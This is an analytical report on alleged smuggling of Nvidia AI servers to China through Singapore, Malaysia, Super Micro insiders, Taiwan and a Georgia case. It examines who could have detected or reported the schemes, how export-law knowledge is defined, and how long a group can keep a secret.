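The Singapore inquiry began with a tip-off. K Shanmugam, then minister for home affairs and law, told reporters on 3 March 2025 that the police had received it anonymously, that it had not come from any government, and that the United States had made no request, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025). The tip-off concerned servers, possibly containing Nvidia chips, that were going to Malaysia and perhaps on to an unknown destination, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips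 fraud* (2026).

Tan instead traces the case to a US investigation into whether DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company whose free assistant became popular in January 2025, had bought restricted Nvidia chips through third parties in countries such as Singapore. Both accounts could be true, because publicity about DeepSeek could have prompted someone to contact the police. Shanmugam had a motive to stress Singapore's independence, since US lawmakers were calling for strict licensing rules for countries that failed to crack down. But the ministry still maintained in November 2026 that no foreign request had started the inquiry, and no public evidence contradicts it.

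The informant might have been an Aperia employee, a freight agent, a competitor or one of the people later charged. An informant who stays anonymous cannot collect leniency or a reward, so a guilty participant looking for a deal seems the least likely source, though a participant with a grudge is still possible.

Police and customs officers acted quickly on the tip. They opened their inquiry in February 2025, carried out raids on the 26th, arrested nine people, and charged Wei, Woon and Li the next day. The period covered by the fraud charges ends that month, as do the alleged sales to Shi's companies, but by then the alleged lies had been going on for about fifteen months.

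The prosecution has been much slower. The police were looking into 22 individuals and companies. A prosecutor told the court that, by June 2025, they had examined only 35 of 53 electronic devices and were waiting for replies from foreign agencies. Lim was charged on 2 April 2026. In July, all four people received further charges, and companies were charged for the first time. Wei and the Aperia companies have pre-trial conferences on 14 August 2026, and Shi and his two companies are due back in court on 4 January 2027.

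### Why Singapore charges fraud

Singapore does not enforce another country's unilateral export controls, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). It enforces only controls that several countries have agreed on, as its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told parliament in a debate covered in The Star's *Three men charged with fraud in Singapore case*. Sending an Nvidia server to China against US rules is therefore not in itself a crime in Singapore, but lying to buy one can be. Shanmugam described fraud as a false statement that induces someone to act as they otherwise would not have. In March 2025 he suggested that the victims might be Singapore's own agencies, which had received customs documents listing a doubtful final destination, but the alleged victims in the fraud charges are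 the suppliers.

Prosecutors therefore do not have to prove that the servers held controlled chips or reached China. If Aperia International promised Dell that it would be the end user and then sold the servers to NJ Global Financial, the resale alone may show that the promise was false. Most of the evidence for that would be in Singapore. The lie to Dell could still be a crime even if a Malaysian company ended up running the servers lawfully under US rules.

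The approach also leaves some gaps. A freight agent who moves a server, suspecting only that the shipment breaks US law, has probably committed no offence in Singapore and has no obvious Singapore crime to report, unless he knows that someone lied to a supplier or to customs. The police also depend on the supplier for records of what the buyer said. In its separate inquiry into Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, the Ministry of Home Affairs complained that Super Micro had provided "limited cooperation". Singapore raised this with US authorities in July 2025 and repeated its request several times from September, with little result. In March 2026, the Justice Department brought its own case about diverted Super Micro servers, which might explain some of the reluctance.

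Each fraud count carries the same maximum sentence as each US export violation in the Janford Realtor case.

Being exposed to prosecution in two countries also complicates any bargain. Someone who confessed in Singapore could ask prosecutors there to reduce or drop the fraud charges, but those prosecutors could not promise anything about a US indictment. Shanmugam said that Singapore would support a US investigation if the servers proved to contain controlled chips, so a confession to the Singapore police could become evidence in an American court. Someone who went to BIS first could still be prosecuted in Singapore, because a promise from US officials would not bind prosecutors there. A cautious participant would want agreements with both governments before saying anything, but would need to reveal a good deal to get them.

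Leaving the country may look easier, and six of the suspects in the Megaspeed inquiry have stayed out of Singapore since February 2025. But leaving is less attractive to a Singaporean executive with a house and a career there.

### The trail in Malaysia

The servers went from Singapore to Malaysia, and Shanmugam said in March 2025 that his government did not know whether they had stayed there. He asked Malaysia and the United States for information. Malaysia's trade ministry opened an inquiry the same day with the police, customs and the communications regulator, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Nvidia AI chip fraud case under probe*. The police opened their own investigation in April 2025, following US allegations, to find out whether Malaysia was a transit hub or whether local "proxy companies" had taken part, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion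 since April 2025* (2026).

Any such companies may have faced little risk under Malaysian export law at the time. Malaysia began to require a permit for the export, transshipment or transit of high-performance US AI chips only on 14 July 2025, five months after the raids in Singapore. The trade ministry described the rule as closing a gap while it considered adding the chips to its list of controlled goods, according to The Sun's *Malaysia requires permits for US-origin AI chip exports to tighten regulations*. Before then, a warehouse worker in Malaysia who saw Nvidia servers leaving for China could have reported a false customs declaration, but the export itself may have been legal.

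The new rule rests on a "catch-all" section of Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act, which covers goods not on the control list. Anyone who knows or has reasonable grounds to suspect that such goods could be misused must notify the authorities at least 30 days before shipping, according to The Star's *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips* (2025). Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* explains that the section concerns goods that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction, although the trade ministry presented the permit as a requirement for all exports of these chips. A forwarder who believed that a server was going to a Chinese chatbot company could therefore argue that he did not suspect such a use. The courts might reject that argument, but the uncertainty makes it harder for an honest employee to tell what he must report.

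In October 2026 news emerged that Malaysia had intercepted servers with AI chips worth US$12.2 million. The servers were being sent from one Asian country to another, and their shipping papers described them as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). The seizure shows that Malaysian officers can find such goods despite a false description. The shipment was worth about 3 per cent of the trade reported in the Singapore case.

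Malaysia's other recent steps suggest that its authorities know little about the chips that have already passed through the country. On 13 November 2026, the trade ministry was still working with customs to find out whether chips imported by Megaspeed and its Malaysian affiliate had left Malaysia, according to AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026). Six days later, a deputy minister told parliament that Malaysia would review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, as Alhadjri and Zain reported in *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (2026).

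The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, then asked the United States for the names of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips into Malaysia, because his officials had no proper records of them, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). Server makers already know the names of their direct customers, and BIS will now receive more of these names through licence applications. Malaysian customs officers must rely largely on what importers declare. Public information still traces the servers in the Aperia case only as far as Malaysia, and neither government has announced who received them or whether they went on to China.

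## Insiders at the server makers and the Megaspeed orders

The defendants in Singapore allegedly had to persuade Dell, Super Micro and Asus that they would run the servers themselves. In a much larger case in New York, prosecutors allege that two people inside Super Micro helped deceive their colleagues. In March 2026 they charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and director, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom they call a broker and "fixer". In December they added Shuwei "Sam" Shao to the case, a Chinese businessman who allegedly bought servers for Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company. Sun has pleaded guilty. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang and Shao are fugitives. The claims about these three are allegations.

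The court papers in the Houston case don't show anyone at Lenovo helping Alan Hsu when he lied to the company. An insider can find out which answers will satisfy the compliance team, press the team to release an order, and learn when auditors are coming. This may not look strange, because a sales executive's job includes getting orders through.

An insider also brings risks. His employer can search his emails, and he may have a senior job and a home where US agents can reach him, as Liaw did in California. He must also still get the orders past the compliance team. Liaw and Chang allegedly had to keep deceiving their colleagues for about two years, whereas Brian Raymond, the Alabama businessman in the Janford Realtor case, allegedly supplied GPUs through his own company, where he may have had nobody else to get past.

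### Company-1 and its $2.5 billion of servers

Prosecutors call the front company in the March indictment "Company-1" and place it in Southeast Asia. According to the Justice Department, Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China, and directed some of Company-1's executives to order servers as if the company would use them. Once the servers arrived from Taiwan, a shipping and logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes before they went on to China. The defendants and the executives allegedly prepared false records naming Company-1 as the end user.

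The scheme began around October 2023, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million of them went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. The Justice Department has not put a value on everything that reached China.

The $510 million was a fifth of Company-1's purchases, made in about three weeks at roughly seven times the average weekly rate. The AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect on 15 May 2025 and would have put new licence requirements on much of Southeast Asia, which may explain the hurry.

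CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* reports that Super Micro put a $61.8 million order for 232 servers on hold in 2024, after its own staff and the chip maker's became suspicious. At that order's price of about $266,000 a server, Company-1 would have bought about 9,400 servers, and about 1,900 of them would have gone to China in those three weeks. The true numbers may be lower, because the indictment also covers servers with newer B200 chips, which cost more.

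At least six people allegedly knew what Company-1 was for: Liaw, Chang, Sun, a second broker whom prosecutors call Broker-1, and two or more of Company-1's executives. The customers in China must have known as well. This is a small group for a $2.5 billion scheme. The Gatekeeper network employed 30 or more people to handle far less, mostly because workers had to disguise the goods before they left the United States. Company-1's servers could leave openly because Super Micro exported them itself and, with a Southeast Asian company as the declared end user, probably needed no licence. With insiders at Super Micro, the scheme therefore didn't need a labelling crew, an American warehouse or a false US exporter.

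The count leaves out whoever repacked thousands of servers, and prosecutors may know of other participants they have not described. Blockport's *Three Tied to Super Micro, OBON Indicted in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026) links a Thai company, OBON, to the case. It also reports that Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, denies having dealt with OBON or Super Micro or having had any part in the alleged acts. US authorities had charged neither company as of 8 May 2026.

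### Compliance holds, audits and dummy servers

As Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance team put holds on shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which draws on the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly tried to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly worked with Company-1's executives to manage what auditors could see, arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and helped produce false leases to show that Company-1 had enough data-centre space.

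A "friendly" auditor could be one who knew about the scheme or one who merely asked few questions. None of the four people charged is an auditor. The leases look like a weaker point for the smugglers, because if the data centres existed, a compliance officer could have contacted their owners directly and learned that Company-1 had no such space. But a compliance team that relies on a colleague in the Taiwan office to deal with an Asian customer may never contact the owners.

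In August 2025 Super Micro audited sites where Company-1 was supposedly storing its servers. By then the real machines had allegedly gone to China, and the defendants had replaced them with thousands of "dummy" servers, which were non-working physical copies. Whoever supplied these copies must have known that they did not work, but could have believed that they were for training or display.

Even if every copy was perfect, the auditors should have asked why the servers were not running. AI servers lose value quickly as newer chips come out, so a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on them has a strong reason to switch them on. An eight-GPU server draws roughly ten kilowatts, so 9,400 of them would need more than 90 megawatts, which only a very large data centre could supply. Thousands of servers in storage are not proof of smuggling, since data centres often open late.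 But an auditor could have asked for electricity bills, which nobody could fake by putting copies in a warehouse.

The Commerce Department arranged its own inspection, a post-shipment verification, in December 2025. Before the inspectors came, Sun and Broker-1 allegedly unpacked some of the same dummy servers at a warehouse that Company-1 rented, changed their labels and serial-number stickers, and repacked them in Super Micro's boxes. Sun then made false statements to a Commerce officer during the visit, according to the indictment.

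Surveillance cameras recorded the two men at work, and the Justice Department published stills from the footage along with the charges. In its press release, the department did not say who owned the cameras or how investigators got the recordings. The warehouse's owner could have handed them over, which would be a report by an outsider, or agents could have obtained them by legal order, which would mean that investigators already knew where to look.

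Investigators were probably interested in the case by then. On 8 December 2026 Attorney General Todd Blanche said that the department had been looking into it "for over a year", as quoted in Scribner's *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (2026). The inquiry must therefore have begun before the inspection or within days of it. If the inquiry came first, the inspection may have been a test of investigators' suspicions, and the dummy servers would have made things worse for the defendants by adding a false statement to an official to the export offence.

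### Super Micro's hold on Megaspeed

Prosecutors added the Megaspeed orders to the case in a superseding indictment, which replaces an earlier one and can add defendants or allegations. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) describes the diversion as partly "on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers". Megaspeed is not a defendant. The new defendant, Shao, is a Chinese electronics executive, according to PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026).

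Among the businesses Shao owns is a developer of parts for China's missiles and radars, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026). He allegedly paid for servers for Megaspeed and its customers, coordinated their shipment to China, and used his companies to hide who the orders were for. One customer was allegedly a conglomerate with ties to the Chinese military. Shao is believed to be in China, where US agents can't arrest him.

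Super Micro placed a compliance hold on Megaspeed around late February 2025. Publicity about the Singapore police raids in the Aperia case on February 26 may have prompted the hold. The compliance team may also have reached its own view, because Sun allegedly told Liaw that Megaspeed could not pass the company's checks and was therefore not a customer.

Liaw allegedly responded by asking Sun to order more than 1,000 Nvidia-equipped servers for Shao through a Japanese company, and wrote in a text that the real buyer was Megaspeed. At the price in the 2024 order, that many servers would cost over $266 million. The alleged request, as reported by Inquisitr, does not establish that the servers were delivered.

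A hold on a named customer stops the goods only if the seller can recognise that customer under another name. A compliance officer would have no obvious reason to connect a Japanese company's order with Megaspeed. Liaw allegedly knew of the connection and hid it from the people who needed to know. An honest executive in his position would have been best able to make the hold work.

The hold still meant that another company had to place the order, with at least one more person there to deal with Sun. The loss of the shipment in Atlanta seems to have pushed Hsu towards a larger network in much the same way. The hold also produced some of the most damaging evidence. Liaw could otherwise have argued that he thought Megaspeed was an acceptable customer, but prosecutors can now point to a message in which he allegedly named a blocked customer as the real buyer.

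The other messages suggest that the two men were friendly. Around 1 April 2025 Liaw thanked Shao for "bringing big business", and later that month he asked for a photograph of the boss. Shao sent a group picture that included Megaspeed's former chief executive. Prosecutors presumably quote this exchange to show that Liaw knew whose orders he was handling. The indictment refers to an "Owner-1", who appears to match Alice Huang, the former head of Megaspeed, but it does not name her or allege that she did anything wrong.

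In July 2025 Liaw allegedly told Shao that Super Micro was starting to take orders for Nvidia-equipped servers and urged him to order 256 quickly. The message fits prosecutors' account that sales and revenue motivated the scheme. A seller's insider doesn't need a bribe if the diverted orders count as his own success at work. This probably makes him less likely to defect, because reporting the customer would mean giving up sales his employer had rewarded or praised.

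### Press reports and the no-sell list

Suspicions about Megaspeed became public well before the charges. In October 2025 the New York Times published an article about Alice Huang, asking in the headline whether China was buying banned Nvidia chips. Liaw allegedly sent Shao a screenshot of the article, and Shao replied with a sobbing emoji. Megaspeed has said it is conducting an internal inquiry and runs a "legitimate and lawful business".

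Nothing in the allegations suggests that the article started a race to confess, even though it gave everyone involved reason to think investigators might soon have questions. Two months later Sun and Broker-1 were allegedly preparing dummy servers for the Commerce inspectors. They may have thought that publicity about Megaspeed did not threaten Company-1, or that it was too late to stop.

Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list in June 2025, about four months after Super Micro's hold and four months before the article. Such a listing works only if the server makers apply it too, and they face the same difficulty with orders placed in another company's name. Liaw's message about 256 servers came the month after the listing.

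Nvidia had an earlier chance to stop Megaspeed, when it reviewed the company as a prospective customer. Reuters' *US charges person working on behalf of Megaspeed with diverting Nvidia technology* (2026) reports that Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, testified to a House committee that Megaspeed's lack of revenue or clear ownership had raised no serious concerns in that review. Nvidia's lack of concern about revenue is easier to defend, since new cloud companies have to buy equipment before they can rent it out. The unclear ownership is more serious because, under the headquarters requirement, a seller that did not know who owned a customer could not be sure whether it needed a licence.

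Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has acknowledged a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, which has drawn attention to what he and Nvidia knew. He told lawmakers in early December 2026 that Nvidia had not found evidence that Megaspeed diverted its chips, and promised to "get to the bottom" of the matter. Blanche said the Justice Department had no evidence that Huang had broken the law. Huang's statement is compatible with the no-sell listing, because a company can stop supplying a customer on suspicion alone. But the listing shows that someone at Nvidia had doubts about Megaspeed by the summer of 2025.

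### Sun's plea and Liaw's trial

Liaw and Sun both pleaded not guilty on 1 April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). Liaw was released on a $5 million bond, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro co-founder pleads not guilty to smuggling billions of dollars*. Sun changed his plea on 8 October and, AsiaOne reported, admitted conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. The March indictment had charged him with all of these except obstruction.

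Sun pleaded guilty as part of a deal with prosecutors, and the court will sentence him in September 2027, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Neither Constantin nor AsiaOne reports that he agreed to cooperate, and his lawyer declined to comment. A plea deal may cover only the charges a defendant admits, without requiring cooperation. The December indictment describes an exchange between Sun and Liaw, but prosecutors quote text messages throughout, so they could have found it on a phone without Sun's help.

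Agents arrested Sun almost seven months before his plea, and he denied the charges at first, so the plea is not a self-report. It removes much of the doubt about whether a conspiracy existed, because nobody can conspire alone, but it does not prove that Liaw or Chang belonged to it. A jury will have to use other evidence to decide whether Liaw did.

Liaw's trial was due to start on 2 November 2026, but the court moved it to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena, according to Rubenfeld's *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena* (2026). The lawyer argued that the company's response could produce documents relevant to the defence. Liaw faces up to 20 years in prison on the most serious charge.

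Super Micro is not a defendant. It said in March that the alleged conduct broke its policies and was designed to evade its controls. It put Liaw and Chang on leave and ended its contract with Sun, and Liaw later left the board. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, argued that the three had deceived the company too. The independent directors began an investigation, and by August the company said its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme.

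The word "current" matters because Liaw was himself a senior leader for nearly all of that period. The finding also comes from an inquiry that the company's own board commissioned, though outside lawyers and consultants supported the work. Prosecutors and regulators have kept asking for records. Fortune (2026) reported that the grand jury wants documents about Liaw and others named in the indictment, and that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listed companies, has asked about several customers, including the one in the indictment.

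### Nine people charged in Taiwan

On 24 August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people with illegally exporting "high-end AI servers" to mainland China, as the Associated Press (2026) reported. One of the nine worked for Nvidia and two for Super Micro. The case, brought in Keelung, concerns 130 servers with Blackwell-generation B300 chips.

If the charges are right, the scheme had help inside two companies that were each supposed to check on the buyer. Super Micro's 2024 order failed partly because employees at the chip designer also had to vet it and had doubts. A buyer with a friendly manager at the server maker may still fail that second check, and an ally at the chip designer could reduce the risk. But relying on three insiders also adds three people who could confess, and each has colleagues who might notice something.

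Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people over 130 servers, whereas New York prosecutors have charged four over several thousand. As in Gatekeeper, the difference may only reflect how many suspects were within reach, since two of the four charged in New York are fugitives. Insiders were among the nine, but the charges alone do not establish whether one of them exposed the scheme or what first alerted the authorities.

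### Who else could have noticed

Many people outside the core group in the New York case handled something that did not fit the official story. The logistics company's workers, for example, moved servers from a well-known maker's packaging into plain boxes. They worked in Southeast Asia, unlike the warehouse representative in New Jersey who photographed relabelled equipment, and a US export rule may have meant little to them. They may also have reasonably assumed that the customer wanted unmarked boxes to protect expensive goods from theft.

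Payments for Company-1's orders passed through banks in New York. US banks must report suspicious transactions, but large transfers to a server maker would have matched real invoices for real goods. A bank would have needed to know where Company-1's money came from or where the servers went next to see the problem.

Nvidia might have noticed that Company-1 did not ask for the repairs, software help and spare parts that a company running thousands of new servers would normally need. An Nvidia spokesperson, quoted in CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation*, called diversion "a losing proposition" because Nvidia does not service diverted systems. The lack of service makes diverted servers less useful to their buyers, but it would help detect them only if somebody compared a large customer's support requests with the number of machines it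 had bought.

Some outsiders doubted Super Micro's management for other reasons. The short seller Hindenburg Research, which profits when a company's share price falls, published a critical report in August 2024 that objected to Super Micro's rehiring of Liaw. The accounting firm EY resigned as Super Micro's auditor, writing that it could no longer rely on what management told it. Super Micro received Justice Department subpoenas after the Hindenburg report, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Indictment of Super Micro Co-Founder Has a Long Backstory* (2026). The report may not have led investigators to Company-1, since the subpoenas may have concerned Super Micro's accounts. Both warnings came while Company-1 was still buying servers, and Liaw remained in his job.

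The table lists the people and organisations outside the core group who could have noticed something. Even where no report is public, they may have made one privately.

| Who | What they could have seen | What they are publicly known to have done |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro's compliance team | Company-1's rapid growth; Megaspeed's failure to pass checks | Put holds on both and began audits of Company-1 |
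| Auditors who visited Company-1 | Thousands of servers in storage and not in use | Nothing public |
| Other staff at Company-1 | Servers leaving soon after they arrived | Nothing public |
| Logistics company's workers | Servers going into unmarked boxes, and the address on them | Nothing public |
| Maker of the dummy servers | An order for thousands of machines that did not work | Nothing public |
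| Owners of the data centres in the false leases, if they exist | Company-1 had not rented the space | Nothing public |
| Warehouse owner or security staff | Two men changing labels before an inspection | Cameras recorded it; how investigators got the footage is not public |
| Commerce Department inspectors | Dummy servers, their serial numbers and Sun's answers | Inspected in December 2025, three months before the charges |
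| Banks in New York | Very large payments for Company-1's orders | Nothing public |
| Nvidia's customer reviewers | Megaspeed's missing revenue and unclear ownership | Raised no serious concerns at first; Nvidia stopped sales in June 2025 |
| Nvidia's support staff | Few requests for help from a very large customer | Nothing public |
| Staff at the Japanese company, if it placed the order | An order for more than 1,000 servers that it would not run | Nothing public |
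| Hindenburg Research and EY | Liaw's return to the company; doubts about management's word | Hindenburg published a report; EY resigned |
| New York Times reporters | Megaspeed's purchases and its little-known chief executive | Published an article in October 2025 |

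## Which participants know what is going on

The workers who repacked Company-1's servers and the banks that cleared its payments could have noticed something strange, but few of them could have told the authorities that Company-1 was a front. Dozens of people can handle a shipment when only a few are able to expose the scheme. The second premise, that enough of the parties know what is going on, depends on how many people are able to expose it.

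### Degrees of knowledge

Some participants know that the chips are going to China illegally. Alan Hsu's guilty plea indicates that he knew, and prosecutors allege that Super Micro's Wally Liaw did too, though Liaw denies the charges. Others suspect it and avoid finding out. One of the men who relabelled equipment in the New Jersey warehouses comes close to this. According to O'Neill, he told agents that Fanyue Gong had never explained the purpose of the work but that he suspected "it was not a good thing". He had also learned from the news and online videos that such equipment could not go to China. Somebody else repackaged the boxes after he left, and he did not know where they went.

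Some participants see only a single odd fact. The logistics company that stored those boxes received orders with no description of the contents, which could indicate smuggling or just a clerk's carelessness. The smugglers deceive others completely, as Lenovo says Hsu deceived it.

| What the person knows | Example | What the person could report | Witting participant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goods are going to China illegally | Hsu | The customer, the payments and the route | Yes |
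| Probably something illegal, but avoids finding out | Possibly the man who relabelled boxes | Addresses, fellow workers and who paid him | Yes, if he avoided it deliberately |
| One odd fact | The logistics company | The odd fact and who gave the orders | No |
| Nothing wrong | Lenovo, by its own account | What the buyer said | No |

Outsiders often can't tell how much a participant knows. Fox alleges that a man from the Shenzhen company told Benlin Yuan to make sure the six inspectors did not say that the goods were bound for China. The instruction suggests that at least some of the inspectors knew or could have guessed the destination, but it may only have been a precaution.

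People who avoid finding out what is going on complicate the argument that smuggling is fragile. They may be guilty, so they count as witting participants, but they can reveal much less than an organiser can. A scheme that adds ten of them has ten more people who might talk, but perhaps none who could name the customer.

### When suspicion counts as knowledge

US export regulations treat deliberate ignorance as a form of knowledge. Under the definition that Export Law Blog quotes, a person knows something if he is sure of it or has "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Officials can infer this awareness if he consciously disregarded facts he knew or wilfully avoided learning more.

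The definition puts no number on "high probability". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004) proposed to replace the phrase with "more likely than not" and to add a "reasonable person" standard. Under that proposal, a forwarder who thought his cargo had a 60 per cent chance of going to China would have had knowledge. Under the older wording, which is still in force, he could argue that he did not.

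BIS also gives exporters a list of warning signs, called red flags. They include a product that does not fit the buyer's business, a customer who is reluctant to discuss the end use, a customer who turns down routine installation or training, and a freight forwarder named as the final destination. The last of these appeared in the Gatekeeper case, where the export declarations named a freight facility near Toronto. Sellers can generally rely on what a customer says unless they see a red flag, which they have a duty to ask about. BIS also warns companies not to "self-blind" by discouraging customers from volunteering information.

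Overlooking a red flag is not an offence in itself, but it can become one if the goods are part of a violation, because the regulations forbid anyone to sell, store, transport, finance or forward goods with knowledge that a violation has occurred or is about to. If a warehouse manager ignored obvious signs, BIS can use that as evidence that he knew. To get a prison sentence under the export-control statute, prosecutors must also show that he acted wilfully. The separate smuggling statute, which O'Neill sets out, covers people who help to move or hide goods before export, "knowing the same to be intended for exportation contrary to any law".

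It is less clear when a company knows something. Export Law Blog raised this question after BIS charged Amplifier Research with acting with knowledge of illegal exports. Neither the definition nor the section on offences settles whether every employee's knowledge counts as the company's. This matters in the Super Micro case because Liaw allegedly knew who the real customers were while the compliance team was placing holds on their orders. For counting possible informants, at least, it makes more sense to ask what each person knew.

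### The Zheng, Kelly and English orders

A case in Georgia shows how people who were never in on a scheme can cause it to fail. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* (2026) describes two attempts to buy servers in the names of Thai companies and send them to China. The defendants are Stanley Yi Zheng, who ran a company in Hong Kong; Matthew Kelly, who ran one in New York; and Tommy Shad English, the chief executive of an IT distributor in Georgia. Prosecutors brought the charges in March 2026, and their account is an allegation.

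The three men allegedly began working together in about May 2023. In June they discussed the purchase in a group chat called "GPU Partnership". Kelly wrote that more details were needed about English's company, its customers and its revenue, and English replied, "I fake these weeks ago." In October English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million from a Californian company, supposedly for a Thai buyer. Six hundred of them contained chips that needed a licence for export to China, and English signed a certificate stating that the servers were not going there.

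In January 2024 English paid more than $20 million towards the order. That month, before a compliance review, he asked the server maker to add Zheng and Kelly to the email thread. The server maker replied that Zheng's company was in China and that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was copied in. In early February the chipmaker tried but failed to verify the Thai end user. The server maker put the order on hold and refunded the payment, according to CRN, which says the server maker was probably Super Micro and the chipmaker probably Nvidia.

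The Justice Department describes an order for 750 servers, but CRN describes a purchase order, dated 29 December 2023, for 232 servers costing $61.8 million in total. The price estimates for Company-1's servers are based on this smaller order, which may have been a first instalment of the 750 or a reduced version of the deal.

English tried again in April 2024 with a second Thai company, which he certified as the end user, but that order failed too. The Justice Department says the order was for 500 servers, while CRN reports 500 H100 GPUs, which would fill only about 63 eight-GPU servers.

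English's state of mind is the hardest to judge. He wrote that he asked only that nothing illegal was going on, and that he wanted this in writing. He said the GPUs were "like gold" and that he could not risk losing his partnership with the supplier. That message could have come from an honest distributor or from someone who wanted something to show investigators later. The certificates and the remark about faking documents make the innocent explanation less likely. Prosecutors also cite a July 2023 message in which Zheng told the chat what the chips would sell for in China. If English read it and then relied on a written promise, he could still count as knowing under the regulations.

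### Why a refusal is not a defection

The server maker and the chip maker stopped the first order. Their staff asked questions because they did not know who the customer was. Neither company was part of the agreement, so neither was a defector, meaning a participant who reports the scheme because he knows who the customer is.

A seller who refuses an order keeps the goods out of the smugglers' hands but may know nothing about the customer in China or the other suppliers the smugglers have approached. The buyers get their money back and can try again, as English allegedly did with the same server maker within about three months. A defector, by contrast, could have told the authorities who all three men were and what they planned to do next.

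An Nvidia spokesperson told CRN that the case showed its "due diligence process works well", since the men never received any GPUs. That is fair for these two orders, but English gave the server maker the decisive clue in the first one by adding a Chinese businessman to the emails just before a compliance review. A more careful buyer would not have done that.

Someone may also have defected. CRN reports that in early 2024 BIS received an anonymous email accusing English's company of trying to send controlled goods to China, with screenshots of emails between English, Zheng and others. Employees of the server maker and people who worked for the three defendants would have had access to at least some of these emails. The tip would be a defection only if the sender was part of the scheme. It did not lead to quick arrests. Officers took Kelly's phone and laptop at Newark airport two years later,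 in February 2026, and found the group chat on the phone.

More people may also have known about the plan than joined it. In March 2024 Kelly drafted a message offering possible partners a role as a "pass through partner". In it he mentioned customers in China and called China "a banned country for distribution". Zheng told him to take out every mention of China, and Kelly answered that he had already told other people much the same. Even failed recruiting creates potential informants, because people who turn down such an offer know about the plan, have committed no crime and have no share of the profits to lose.

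### How long a group can keep a secret

The opening section's one-year formula extends to longer periods. If each of the *n* people who know the secret has an independent yearly chance *q* of revealing it, whether by reporting it, boasting about it or making a mistake, the chance that it stays secret for *t* years is (1 − *q*)<sup>*nt*</sup>. If *q* is 1 per cent, a secret shared by 5 people has a 95 per cent chance of lasting a year, and one shared by 30 people has a 74 per cent chance.

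The 1 per cent is an assumption, because nobody has measured how often chip smugglers talk. The idea for the model comes from *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016), which examined whether thousands of scientists could keep a hoax secret. The paper estimated the yearly chance of a leak per person from three exposed secrets: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee study, which withheld treatment from men with syphilis, and faulty forensic work at the FBI. The estimates ranged from about 4 in a million to about 250 in a million.

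At the highest of those rates, a group of 30 would have a 99 per cent chance of keeping its secret for a year. But Grimes counted far more people than could have known, to be generous to the conspirators. For PRISM he used the agency's entire staff of 30,000. For the FBI he used 500 people, although only 28 analysts worked on the hair comparisons at the centre of the scandal. Using 28 instead raises the rate to about 0.44 per cent a year, which is much closer to the assumed 1 per cent.

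The table gives the chance that a secret survives at each of these rates.

| People who know, and for how long | *q* = 0.0245% (Grimes's highest estimate) | *q* = 0.44% (counting 28 analysts) | *q* = 1% (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people, 1 year | 99.9% | 98% | 95% |
| 5 people, 3 years | 99.6% | 94% | 86% |
| 30 people, 1 year | 99% | 88% | 74% |
| 30 people, 3 years | 98% | 67% | 40% |

In the $2.5 billion scheme, prosecutors in New York describe at least six people who allegedly knew, over about two years, what Company-1 was for. If each of the six had a 1 per cent chance of leaking per year, the chance of no leak in two years would be 89 per cent. It would be lower if more people knew.

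Grimes's own equation differs slightly because it treats the chance that somebody talks in a given year as an average rate of leaks. This gives the group of 30 a 77 per cent chance of keeping the secret for a year, instead of 74. The difference is small for small groups, but the equation goes wrong for large ones. Because the rate can never exceed one leak a year, even a secret shared by a million people would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting the year. Readers also objected to the equations in *Reader Comments*, a discussion on the journal's website that included mjrobbins and RichardSJTol (2016), and one reader called the input values "completely unsupportable".

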